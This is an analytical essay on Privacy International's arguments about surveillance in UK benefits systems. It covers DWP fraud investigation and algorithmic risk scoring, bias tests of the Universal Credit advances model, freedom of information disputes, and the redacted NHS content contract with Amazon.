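# Privacy International and Gus Hosein on automated welfare and NHS data contracts

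## Privacy International, Gus Hosein and the argument about benefits systems

Privacy International (PI) is a human rights charity in London that campaigns on privacy and surveillance. Simon Davies, a British activist, founded it in 1990, and Gus Hosein has been its executive director since 2012. For much of its history PI worked on identity cards, intelligence agencies and the export of surveillance equipment. It has since turned to public services. It argues that benefits systems make poor people give up privacy to get support, that secret algorithms decide who is investigated, and that companies gain a role in public services on terms the public cannot see. Its main British targets are the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that pays most benefits and investigates benefit fraud, and the National Health Service (NHS).

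Privacy International's (PI's) profile *Gus Hosein* describes his campaigns against biometric collection and the tracking of migrants. He has also worked as an external evaluator for UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. His own writing on people who depend on support is about humanitarian aid. In 2013 he and Carly Nyst published *Aiding Surveillance*, based on three years' research into aid and development projects that furthered surveillance. According to PI's *Exposing Aiding Surveillance*, the research covered e-health schemes that encouraged more data collection and gave individuals no control over it. PI says it also trained UNHCR staff and that the agency developed a data protection policy a few years later, but the order of events does not prove that the training led to the policy.

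In *Protecting the digital beneficiary*, a later article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Hosein (2018) describes a change in how agencies use records about the people they help. At first, staff use records to confirm what a person tells them, much as an employer might ring a university to check a degree. Later, they use records instead of asking. Call logs replace questions about family, bank records replace questions about need, and a phone company's location data replace the person's account of the journey. Hosein grants that this kind of data "hardly ever lies", because nobody can use a phone without revealing its location, but he objects that the person has no control over the record and no part in telling the story. An accurate call log can still be a bad guide to who supports whom, and a benefits office that reads a bank statement without asking the person about it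 risks a similar mistake.

Neither text deals with the DWP or the NHS contracts, and Hosein appears to have signed nothing on either subject. PI's arguments on both come from the organisation itself, its named researchers and the coalitions it has joined.

### Data matching, fraud and error

Much of PI's evidence about British government comes from requests for official documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOI requests). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates both freedom of information and data protection.

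Data matching means comparing sets of records to find people whose details conflict. The National Fraud Initiative, a government service, does this with records that councils and pension schemes must supply and others that private bodies may volunteer. In 2021 ministers consulted on using it for purposes other than fraud. Privacy International describes its objections in *Welfare policy in the UK today*. It argued, among other things, that matching records to recover debts would punish people for being poor. In August 2022 the government decided not to go ahead "at this stage".

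The line between fraud and error matters more, because every figure in the argument depends on it. Benefit fraud ordinarily means obtaining a benefit by knowingly giving false information or hiding a change. The Department for Work and Pensions uses slightly different definitions in its statistics, set out in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Suppose a claimant's savings grow but their Universal Credit, the benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, stays the same. The overpayment counts as fraud if the claimant failed to report the change, could reasonably be expected to know that it mattered, and gave reviewers evidence or a suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without such evidence or suspicion, it is claimant error. If the claimant reported the savings and staff failed to act, it is official error. Because reviewers need only suspect intent, the published fraud total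 is an estimate of what they believe to be fraud, which is more than courts have found.

### The three stages of a claim

Privacy International follows a benefit claim through three stages: applying, keeping the benefit, and facing investigation. It warns that these stages do not fit every country, and says it does not want to undermine benefits or see them abolished.

The first stage is about exclusion. An applicant may have to produce documents on income, housing and family, give biometric data, or travel long distances to meet caseworkers. Privacy International's *Stage 1* gives the example of "digital by default" systems, where a person who has no computer, or cannot use one well, may never complete a claim for money they are legally entitled to. PI also thinks some governments deliberately make the process onerous to keep applications down.

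Once payments start, Privacy International's complaint is about surveillance and control. Recipients must repeatedly disclose much the same information, and some must account for the food they buy. They have no say over which other databases a benefits office links to their data. The charity argues in *Stage 2* that this gives the state leverage over where people work, how they spend their time and whom they live with. It also argues that companies encourage this because they profit from selling systems that cut spending.

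PI calls the last stage "punishing poverty". It gives the example of a claimant who misses a single meeting or cannot find one of many documents, and the authorities then label the case as fraud. PI also argues in *Stage 3* that low payments push people into hiding small earnings to live. That may well explain why people hide earnings, but doing so would still count as fraud under the DWP's definition.

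Two factual claims in this last part do not fit the British figures well. The first is that deliberate deception by claimants is "generally extremely rare". The DWP puts fraud at 2.2% of all benefit spending in the year to March 2026, and at 6.8% of Universal Credit spending. These are shares of money, not people, and they include suspected cases, but "extremely rare" is hard to defend for Universal Credit. The second claim is that investigating fraud often costs more than it saves. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports an estimate that the DWP's counter-fraud work saved £4.5bn between April 2022 and March 2025. In 2022 the department had announced a £613m investment in counter-fraud staff and data analytics over three years. That is not the full cost of the work, but the full cost would have to be more than seven times as large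 for PI's claim to hold for the DWP. PI was writing about states in general and offers no figures for any of them.

### The United Nations report of 2019

The framework names no country for most of its examples. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, included country cases in a report on digital welfare that he presented to the General Assembly in October 2019. The O'Neill Institute's *Privatization of public services and the risks to human rights* notes that Alston drew on visits to the UK and the US and on 60 submissions from 34 countries. PI made one of the submissions. Alston warned of a "digital welfare dystopia" and, according to the UN's summary, which Statewatch (2019) reproduced, said that the real motives for such programmes were all too often to cut spending, set up surveillance and generate private profit.

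Seven groups, including PI, backed the report in a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *UN: Protect Rights in Welfare Systems' Tech Overhaul* (2019). Three of the statement's cases match PI's stages fairly closely. In India, Human Rights Watch had found that people had to enrol in Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, to get subsidised grain. In the UK, errors in the system that feeds wage data from the tax authority into benefit calculations had delayed or reduced payments to poor families. In Australia and the US, badly designed fraud detection systems had sent debt notices to people who had done nothing wrong. PI's director of strategy, Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion, asked that funders such as the World Bank also be held accountable for these systems.

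The British case shows automation doing harm, but the harm came from wrong data rather than too much data. A feed of wage data also spares claimants from sending in payslips, and PI objects to piles of paperwork at the application stage. A department that has to know someone's wages can get the figure from the claimant or from the tax authority. PI criticises both the paperwork and the linking of databases, and does not state in its framework which it would prefer.

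Alston did not reject the technology either. According to APC, a network of internet rights groups, he concluded that governments should use it to raise the living standards of vulnerable people.

### From a right to a limit on data

PI does not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but its texts on social protection contain one:

1. Social security is a human right.
2. Nobody should have to give up one right in order to exercise another.
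3. People who need the money cannot freely refuse the demands for data that come with it.
4. So a benefits office may collect only the data that are strictly necessary and proportionate for deciding who qualifies.

The obvious objection is that means-tested benefits go to people with low income and few savings, so paying them requires information about each claimant's income, savings and household. How much this weakens the argument depends on which step it challenges.

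Social security is an accepted legal right, and PI cites the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UK has signed. But PI also accepts that states have to realise such rights progressively, with the resources they have. The right therefore leaves open who qualifies for a given payment, and a government can argue that it could have paid the money it loses to people who do not qualify to people who do. PI says of efforts to make benefits systems more efficient that more surveillance and lower payments "are not legitimate goals". This claim is weak because stopping a payment to someone who does not qualify also lowers the total paid.

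Means-testing is a serious problem for the second step of the argument if that step is taken literally. If any loss of privacy is the surrender of a right, then even asking for a payslip is wrong and only universal benefits would be acceptable. Privacy International does not hold this view. It asks that data collection be necessary and proportionate "to make a fair assessment" of eligibility, so it accepts that there will be an assessment and that this will need data. On this milder reading, people should not have to give up more privacy than the decision requires.

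PI is right that a parent who cannot pay the rent without Universal Credit is in no position to refuse its conditions. Taxpayers cannot refuse the tax authority either, and few people think this makes tax returns illegitimate, so a lack of consent does not by itself make a demand for data wrong. But it does mean that a department cannot defend the demand by saying the claimant agreed, and has to show that it needs the information. Claimants also have more at stake, because a taxpayer in a dispute usually still has an income, while a claimant may lose the money for food until the dispute is settled.

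So the conclusion holds, in a form that allows quite a lot of checking. Undeclared earnings, partners and savings account for more than £6 in every £10 that the DWP overpays on Universal Credit through fraud, so questions about wages, household and savings pass PI's own test for that benefit. The same questions would fail for the State Pension, which depends on age and National Insurance contributions and of which the DWP overpays only 0.2%. Drug tests and questions about groceries are hard to justify for either benefit.

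The harder disagreement is over method. To learn whether a claimant has too much in savings, a department can ask for a statement, ask the bank about a claimant it already suspects, or have banks search the accounts of everyone on the benefit. It wants the same fact each time, but the number of innocent people whose records it examines varies greatly. If the wide search catches more fraud, PI's standard doesn't settle whether that search is "strictly necessary", because it has no rule for weighing accuracy against intrusion. Most disputes about benefit checks are of this kind.

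### How much of public sector fraud is benefit fraud?

PI's 2022 article on welfare policy makes the narrower, checkable claim that the government blurs benefit fraud with fraud against the public sector as a whole. Its best example is the government's plan of that year to fight fraud in the welfare system, which introduced the scale of the problem with a figure of £29.0bn, the estimated cost of all public sector fraud, including tax fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions (2022) did the same in its annual report for 2021-22, where "at least £29 billion" appears under the heading "Fraud against the welfare system". The sentence assigns the sum to the public sector, so the figure is not false, but a reader who skims the heading and the number will take it for the cost of welfare fraud.

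PI then calculates welfare's actual share of fraud, using the total from the Government Counter Fraud Function's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Bulletin 2019-20* (2021), which estimates fraud at between £29.3bn and £52bn a year. The range is that wide almost entirely because fraud outside tax and welfare could be anything from £2.5bn to £25bn. PI says that welfare fraud is less than a quarter of the low total and an eighth of the high one, but doesn't state the welfare figure it used. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2022* (2022) gives a figure that fits, £6.5bn of fraud for 2021-22. That is 22% of £29.3bn and 12.5% of £52bn, so the arithmetic is right.

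The inputs match less well. The total is for 2019-20, but the welfare figure is for two years later, after a steep rise during the pandemic. Reddaway (2024), in *Eyes on the prize*, puts overpayments at 2.4% of benefit spending in 2019-20, against the 4.0% that the DWP reported for 2021-22. This mismatch weakens PI's case, because a welfare figure from 2019-20 would have given a smaller share. However, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee described the £25bn at the top of the range as "fraud and error". If the total includes error and the welfare figure doesn't, the division understates welfare's share, which favours PI.

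A later estimate avoids both problems. Reddaway (2024), in *How much fraud and error does government face today?*, gives the National Audit Office's total for fraud and error in 2023-24 as £55bn to £81bn, of which £39bn was in tax and £10bn in welfare. Welfare's share was therefore 12% to 18%. These figures support PI's point, and the loss in tax is about four times the loss in benefits.

The DWP's latest estimates, from May 2026, compare with those PI probably used as follows.

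| What the DWP overpaid | 2021-22 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | £6.5bn (3.0% of spending) | £6.8bn (2.2%) |
| Claimant error | £1.5bn (0.7%) | £2.0bn (0.6%) |
| Official error | £0.7bn (0.3%) | £1.1bn (0.4%) |
| Total | £8.6bn (4.0%) | £9.9bn (3.2%) |

The sums rose because spending on benefits rose to £308.6bn, even though the rate of fraud fell. In 2025-26 the department also underpaid claimants by £1.2bn through its own errors.

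The DWP's own method supports a further objection PI made to the 2022 figure. When claimants failed to respond to a review or supply evidence, and then gave up the benefit, statisticians counted the case as fraud even if nobody had suspected it. On Universal Credit, such cases came to 2.1% of spending, or roughly £850m of the £6.5bn. The department has since changed its rule and now counts claimants who do not engage as fraudulent only if fraud was already suspected. It classes most of the others, worth £1.1bn in 2025-26, as "inconclusive" and leaves them out of the headline figure.

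A share of 12% or 18% is a good reason not to put a £29bn figure at the front of a plan about benefits, and to look harder elsewhere. The Government Counter Fraud Function reported that about 90% of its 16,000 staff worked on tax and welfare, which it called the areas of highest "known loss". But loss is known only where someone measures it, and the Public Accounts Committee found that much other spending had no formal measurement.

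Benefit fraud's share of all fraud does very little to show whether checks on benefits are justified. A loss of £6.8bn would be worth reducing whether it made up a tenth of all fraud or half. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26* reports that the auditor again qualified his opinion on the accounts because of fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension. Some remedies don't involve watching claimants. Dunton (2026), in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, reports that the Public Accounts Committee wanted the department to do more about mistakes by its own staff. Judging a particular check requires knowing what it costs, how much it recovers, and how many of the people it singles out had claimed correctly. National totals don't include this information, so PI looked for documents on how the DWP selects the people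 it investigates.

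## How the UK welfare department investigates and selects claimants

In May 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published online its 995-page, two-part staff guide to investigating benefit fraud. Privacy International (PI) read all of it, and its *Shedding light on the DWP Part 1* (2021) describes what investigators may do once they suspect a claimant. The guide did not explain how the DWP comes to suspect anyone, and PI tried to find out through freedom of information requests.

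### The investigation guide

The DWP's main covert power is "directed surveillance" under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Surveillance is directed if it is covert but not intrusive, serves a specific investigation, and is likely to produce private information about the suspect or anyone else. Intrusive surveillance means, roughly, watching or listening inside a home or a private vehicle. An investigator with authorisation for directed surveillance can therefore follow a claimant along the street and film them, but cannot put a microphone in the claimant's home. Staff generally don't need authorisation to look at a public social media page once, but should consider getting it if they want to look more than twice.

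The department has no power under that Act to carry out intrusive surveillance, obtain communications data (records of who contacted whom, and when) or use covert human sources, meaning people who build a relationship with someone in order to pass on information about them. PI is suspicious that the guide still spends eight pages on covert sources. Staff must discourage such people and ask a central office whether they may use any further information these people send in. PI is right that this leaves a gap, but a department that runs a public fraud hotline needs some rule for neighbours who call repeatedly.

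Much of an investigation involves asking other organisations for records. Under the Social Security Fraud Act 2001, banks, insurers, credit reference agencies, energy suppliers and telecoms companies must hand over information if the DWP has reasonable grounds to think a person is or could be involved in a benefit offence. A longer table in the guide lists organisations that investigators can approach and the legal basis for each. Airlines can give travel dates, bingo clubs and gyms can give membership details, and harbour masters can give the movements of a boat. NHS trusts can give next of kin and dates of admission. The DWP says PayPal is willing to answer a standard data protection letter.

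The department also wants "as much media coverage as possible" for its prosecutions, because it thinks coverage deters fraud. PI concludes that the department works with tabloids to build a story about "benefits cheats", but the passage on publicity supports only the claim that the department seeks coverage and hopes it will frighten people.

The DWP replied that PI "grossly mischaracterises" its powers. PI's article quotes the legal limits accurately, so the complaint can only be about the framing, where the department has a point. The powers depend on a specific investigation or a suspected offence, but PI tells readers that the DWP can surveil "you", your neighbours and your loved ones, and calls it a "surveillance machine". PI also has no figures for how often investigators use any of these powers. PI's reading has been harder to check since the DWP removed the guide from the government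 website in 2024. When someone asked for the guide that year, the department refused the request as vexatious and said that the guide was now on an internal site and no longer a single document.

### The requests of 2019 and 2020

Privacy International's *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2* gives the charity's account of its correspondence with the DWP. In July 2019 PI asked how potential cases come to the department's attention. It also asked for the name of the "cutting-edge artificial intelligence" that the department said in its 2017-18 annual report it was developing against organised gangs. The DWP first answered in January 2020, after five months of letters. It pointed to tips from the public and confirmed that it also used data matching and data analysis.

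PI then asked for the matching and analysis system's name, the team in charge, whether a company had built it, the categories of data, the criteria for flagging someone, and the code. The DWP refused to give the data categories, the criteria or the code, saying disclosure would "prejudice the prevention and detection of fraud and crime". In March 2020 it said that its artificial intelligence programme had no specific name and that it was still exploring techniques such as machine learning. PI fairly objects that the department had publicly promoted something it had barely begun to build.

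In its summary, PI claims more than the DWP's answers support. It says the people the DWP investigates are flagged "by an algorithm", although the department had mentioned tips from the public first. PI doubted that tips were the main route because informers are unreliable, but it had no figures to support this. The exchange established only that data matching is one way an investigation can start.

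*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) lists documents that the DWP released in the summer of 2019 to a requester other than PI. These include draft agreements to match Universal Credit claims against Land Registry and student loan records, and memoranda on sharing data with the tax authority and the Home Office. Some of the data categories that the DWP withheld from PI in 2020 were therefore already public.

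### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

The worry about helping fraudsters has a real basis. Fraudsters quickly exploited the DWP's move to online applications for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites a National Audit Office estimate of 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98m and £147m. In 2019 the DWP also saw people sharing advice on social media about how to commit this fraud.

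How far this justifies secrecy depends on what the requester wants to know. The case for secrecy is strongest for code and thresholds. If a system flags claims above a certain score, or with a certain combination of answers, anyone who knows the rule can write an application that avoids being flagged.

Disclosing data categories is different, because knowing that the DWP checks property records does not help someone who owns an undeclared house, and may well put them off claiming. The department already publicises prosecutions as a deterrent. A list complete enough to reveal which records it never checks would be an exception.

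An error rate could help a fraudster if it measures the share of frauds that the system misses, since that gives the odds of getting away with it. The share of flags that turn out to be wrong is of little use for this.

Bias tests report results for broad groups, and the DWP has undermined its own case for keeping them secret. In July 2024 it withheld its test of the model that scores requests for advances. According to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the DWP said publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". It soon released a redacted version to an FOI requester, and a year later it published a new test with full tables.

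Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports a further argument from Amnesty International, that risk scores often rely on traits such as race or disability, which a person cannot change in order to cheat. This holds for an honest person's real traits, but less well for a fraudster with an invented identity, who can choose any age or nationality. The National Audit Office noted in 2023 that fraudsters are more likely to say they are over 25, because the payment is higher. Publishing a table of results by age might therefore help fraudsters a little, though much less than publishing the code would.

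### Why human review may not be enough

The DWP usually defends its systems by saying that a member of staff makes every benefit decision. PI agrees that a person should make the final decision but does not think this is enough. An algorithm has already selected whom staff look at, and the people it selects must answer questions, find documents and perhaps wait for money. If it selects some groups more often than others, those groups carry more of this burden even when every final decision is correct.

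Suppose two groups of equal size commit fraud at the same rate, but a system flags twice as many people in the first group as in the second, and the same share of those flagged in each group are guilty. Even if staff review every flagged case without error, twice as many innocent people in the first group have to prove their innocence. Staff also catch twice as many fraudsters there, so if the department trains its next model on those results, the group will look more fraudulent than it is. Careful review of the flagged cases cannot correct this, because the department has no results for the people it didn't review.

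The logic is sound, but in 2021 PI had no DWP data to show whether it applied to the DWP. PI inferred the risk of discrimination, and of racial bias in particular, from stories about algorithms elsewhere. Later evidence covers several separate systems, and the results differ between them.

### Wrong flags in housing benefit

The department uses a tool that scores every housing benefit claim for the risk that the payment is wrong. The barristers' magazine Counsel identifies it as the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained three years of results. Its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that only one in three of the people reviewed was receiving the wrong amount. In the pilot, the figure was two in three.

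About two-thirds of the flags were wrong, so 200,000 wrong flags imply roughly 300,000 reviews in all. Big Brother Watch says £4.4m was spent on the unnecessary checks, or £22 for each wrong flag. That is cheap for the state, but the figure doesn't include the claimant's time or worry.

A failure rate of two-thirds does not show whether the tool is useful unless it is compared with the results of random checks. If staff picking claims at random would find a wrong payment in one case out of ten, the tool finds them more than three times as often, and dropping it would mean either far more reviews of innocent people or far fewer errors found. If random checks would also find one in three, the tool is useless. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives overpayments as 6.2% of housing benefit spending in 2025-26, but this does not supply the missing comparison. It covers a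 later year, leaves out underpayments, and measures a share of money, which could reflect small errors in many claims or large errors in a few. Big Brother Watch is right that the tool did much worse than its pilot, but has not shown that it does worse than random checks.

Some of the "correct" flags will also have been claimant or official error, not fraud.

### Bias in the Universal Credit advances model

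The advances model is a machine learning system trained on the outcomes of past requests. It scores new requests before payment, and staff review those it rates as high risk. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that a DWP test in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fuller test, which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and gives the size of the differences. In the table, 1 means the group fared the same as the group beside it.

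| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff refused a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
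| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were right much less often. This is the unequal burden PI warned about. People over 65 had a ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, and the DWP advises caution about this figure.

Flagged requests from foreign nationals were about as likely to be refused as those from British nationals, so by that measure the model treated the two groups alike. But because it flagged foreign nationals 2.27 times as often, a foreign national with a legitimate request was also more than twice as likely to face a check. Which measure should define fairness is a value judgment. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the matter. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk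 reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the DWP showed the IMA classified material and assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA took no further action. Even if the model does not use nationality, other claim details that correlate with nationality can produce the same gap.

This model was far less likely to flag people who reported an illness. That is evidence against the suspicion that DWP algorithms single out disabled people, though reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered the DWP's equality questions for it to test for race, which leaves PI's most specific fear untested.

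The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but its method is lenient. It treats a result as good when both ratios move in the same direction. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, even though a flag on a couple was only a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. The department also counts every refusal as a correct flag, even when staff refused someone wrongly.

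Unlike the housing benefit figures, this test compares the model with random checks. The DWP found the model 2.9 times better at finding fraudulent requests than a sample that mixed low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". The department presumably took the same fraction of each group, because if half the sample had come from the high-risk group, the model could have been at most twice as good as the sample. The DWP does not publish the number of flags, so outsiders cannot work out how many were wrong.

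According to Trendall, the DWP told the Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5m in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, and credited other controls with preventing much larger losses. The department has not said what the model cost. It promised to retrain the model, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) concerns a later assessment of the model's effectiveness, so the table describes the model as it was in 2024-25.

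### How heavy is the burden of a review?

The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP risk score with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, hoping to challenge it in court. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers received a random mix of cases with high and low scores, could not see the scores, and appeared to decide each case themselves. Foxglove ended the case after concluding that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing unfair targeting of disabled people. Foxglove does not name the system. Its safeguards match those of the advances model, but Foxglove describes a score for people claiming a benefit, so the two may be different systems.

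This is good evidence that staff don't simply follow the computer. It is less relevant to PI's argument, which is about who gets reviewed and would hold even if caseworkers were perfectly independent.

Reviews triggered by the advances model usually cause little delay. People whom the model flagged and staff then approved got their money a median of one day later than those with no flag. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, however, and these people asked for a loan because they could not wait.

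Other checks can be much harsher. The DWP's Risk Review Team uses data matching, rather than the advances model, on claims already in payment. In 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the DWP had suspended during such reviews. According to figures from later that year cited by Currie and Spring, the department had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them, or 4%. The low share could mean that nearly all the claims were bad, which is possible after the organised fraud of the pandemic, or that many honest people gave up, but the figures don't distinguish between the two.

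In Targeted Case Reviews, staff check Universal Credit claims that may be incorrect. An estimated two million-plus people will be reviewed by the end of the decade, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch's announcement of its 2025 report *Suspicion by Design*. One man told the group that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. These two accounts show that a review can harm someone before any decision is made about their benefit, though not how common such harm is.

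### What the DWP discloses now

PI's difficulty in getting answers was typical. Currie and Spring examined 51 FOI requests about automated fraud detection, made between 2018 and 2024 through the website WhatDoTheyKnow. The DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information for the other four. Requests for a named document were more successful than general questions. In four cases, the department released documents only after a complaint to the ICO. The sample excludes requests made by other routes.

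The government now requires departments to publish records of their important algorithms on a public website. In January 2025 someone asked the DWP for a list of the tools it planned to include. The department refused because it intended to publish the records later, though it could give no date. In its *Decision notice* (2025), the regulator, the ICO, ordered the department to release the list within 30 days, reasoning that the request was only for names and that some of the tools were already in use.

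By April 2026 the DWP had published 12 records. The record for the advances model, published in December 2025, confirms that the model uses claim data and past outcomes, and describes the safeguards. The department withheld 17 fields, saying they would be useful to criminals. That argument fits some of them reasonably well, such as the model's architecture. It is much harder to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing how many requests the model scores, a figure Big Brother Watch had already put at almost a million a year. People can complain to the ICO about an FOI refusal, but there is no equivalent way to challenge what is withheld from these records.

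Campaigners want more than disclosure. Big Brother Watch wants the DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. In its 2025 report *Too Much Technology, Not Enough Empathy*, Amnesty International asks for an independent review of all the department's digital systems and for alternatives to applying online.

The DWP's answers still need careful reading. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to staff for checking, so the statement can be true even though a model selects people for checks. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was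 testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. In 2023 the department had said that those reviews used automation but no machine learning.

### Automated decisions and bank checks in law

When PI wrote, people had a right not to face significant decisions made by automated means alone, unless the law required or authorised such decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make these decisions more widely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it, and provide human review on request.

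These protections apply only where no human has had a meaningful part in the decision. Because DWP staff decide every case, the department can say that its models fall outside the rule, and the Act does little about PI's complaint that selection is itself a burden. To protect staff's judgement, the DWP also does not tell them whether the advances model sent them a case, so they cannot tell the claimant.

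The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 goes further than anything in the 2019 guide. Under the 2001 law, the DWP could ask a bank about a person it had grounds to suspect. Under the new Act, it can require banks to search for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance and appear to break the rules, for instance by holding too much in savings. The previous government tried to introduce a similar power but ran out of time before the 2024 election. The government says that banks will not pass on transaction details and that staff will review each case before making a decision.

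PI's two articles on the DWP predate both Acts, but its argument about selection applies more strongly to the bank checks than to the systems it described, because the bank checks require no prior suspicion. A high balance can have an innocent explanation, such as compensation money that does not count under the savings rules. If a search wrongly flagged 1% of honest claimants, that would be about 10,000 people for every million accounts, and staff would have to contact many of them to find out that nothing was wrong.

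## Undisclosed terms in the NHS deals with Amazon and Palantir

The DWP withholds details of its fraud systems because criminals might use them. Health officials gave other reasons for withholding information about two deals with American companies. They blacked out parts of a contract with Amazon to protect the company's commercial interests. In 2020 they brought in Palantir, which makes data analysis software, before they had finished checking the risks to patients' privacy, and said the pandemic left no time.

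To judge contracts like these, the public needs to know what the company will do, which data it will handle, what the state pays, whether other companies could compete, what safeguards apply, and how the state can leave. Any of these facts can mislead on its own. For example, a price of £0 may be a poor deal if the company gets data or a customer who cannot leave.

### What Amazon received

In July 2019 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, would answer health questions with content from the NHS website. The Department of Health and Social Care had signed the contract with Amazon on 14 December 2018. Privacy International's *Challenge to Big Tech commercial interests in healthcare* dates the charity's FOI request for the contract to 8 October 2019, and the department published a redacted copy eight days later. The notice on the government's contracts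 website, Contracts Finder (2019), lists the contract's value as £0 and records a direct award, without competition.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Master Content License Agreement* (2018) gives Amazon a worldwide, "perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free" licence to use NHS information on symptoms, causes and definitions. Amazon can build and sell products based on this content and quote it in advertising. It must credit the NHS when Alexa reads the content out, and must not change the substance. Despite the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable", Amazon agrees to stop publishing the content if either side ends the deal. It can use the NHS logo only as part of the credit, not in marketing. PI does not mention this limit on the logo when it warns that the NHS could become an "advertising asset".

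The Amazon deal did not include patient records, though some headlines could give that impression. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NHS gives Amazon free use of health data under Alexa advice deal* reproduces a Guardian story, which says that the material excludes patient data. Eva Blum-Dumontet, a senior researcher at PI, told the Guardian that the issue was "transparency" and not "data sharing", according to NHS For Sale's *Amazon gets free use of health data under Alexa advice deal*.

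The deal's privacy risk comes from Alexa itself. Someone who asks Alexa about a late period tells Amazon about it, whether or not the answer comes from the NHS. The contract adds to this risk only if the NHS name encourages more people to ask.

The government's main defence was that more than 2,000 other organisations already used the same content. But NHS For Sale says that the standard contracts allow reuse only in the UK, while Amazon's covers the world. When a peer asked whether the deal had gone out to tender, the answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2020) was that the deal was non-exclusive and that the department wanted to work with makers of other devices. This is a fair reply to the worry about competition, since a rival could ask for the content too.

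A second government claim does not fit the contract. In PublicTechnology's *Amazon’s NHS contract redacted over tech firm’s acceptance of ‘non-standard terms’* (2020), the health minister Baroness Blackwood says the agreement ensures that what people hear from Alexa is "medically verified by the NHS". But the published text lets Amazon decline to use any NHS content "in its sole discretion". Privacy International's *Alexa, what is hidden behind your contract with the NHS?* describes how PI's staff tried Alexa in 2019. Alexa had no answer to many of their questions, and answered some on women's health from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, even where the NHS website covered the subject. The contract permitted these results, but PI doesn't say how many questions it asked, so this was a spot check.

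### The blacked-out clauses

The department redacted the notice period for ending the contract, the limit on each side's liability and several whole paragraphs. The most troubling redaction follows a clause that lets the department notify Amazon if it keeps publishing medical advice the NHS has withdrawn. PI says the redacted lines describe the consequences for Amazon.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, an authority can withhold information if its release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The department told PI that the clauses contained "non-standard terms that Amazon has been willing to enter into", and that other partners might use them to challenge their own agreements. It also said companies would be reluctant to deal with the state if it published such terms.

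PI suspected that the redactions hid a privileged status for Amazon. The department's explanation suggests that at least some of the hidden clauses were probably concessions by Amazon, because its other partners would have little reason to complain about terms worse than their own. Nobody outside can confirm this while the clauses stay hidden. A department that had won good terms would normally want people to know, but the contract forbids it to issue any publicity about the deal without Amazon's written consent.

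PI complained to the ICO in March 2020. The ICO's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2021) records its decision, made in April 2021, more than 18 months after the FOI request. After reading the full contract, the ICO let the department keep most of the redactions but ordered it to release one clause, because the exemption for commercial interests did not apply to that clause at all. The ICO identified the clause only in a confidential annex. In *Amazon Alexa/NHS contract*, PI promised to report anything relevant in the clause, but it appears never to have published the text. The order therefore shows that the department withheld too much, but not that it hid anything important.

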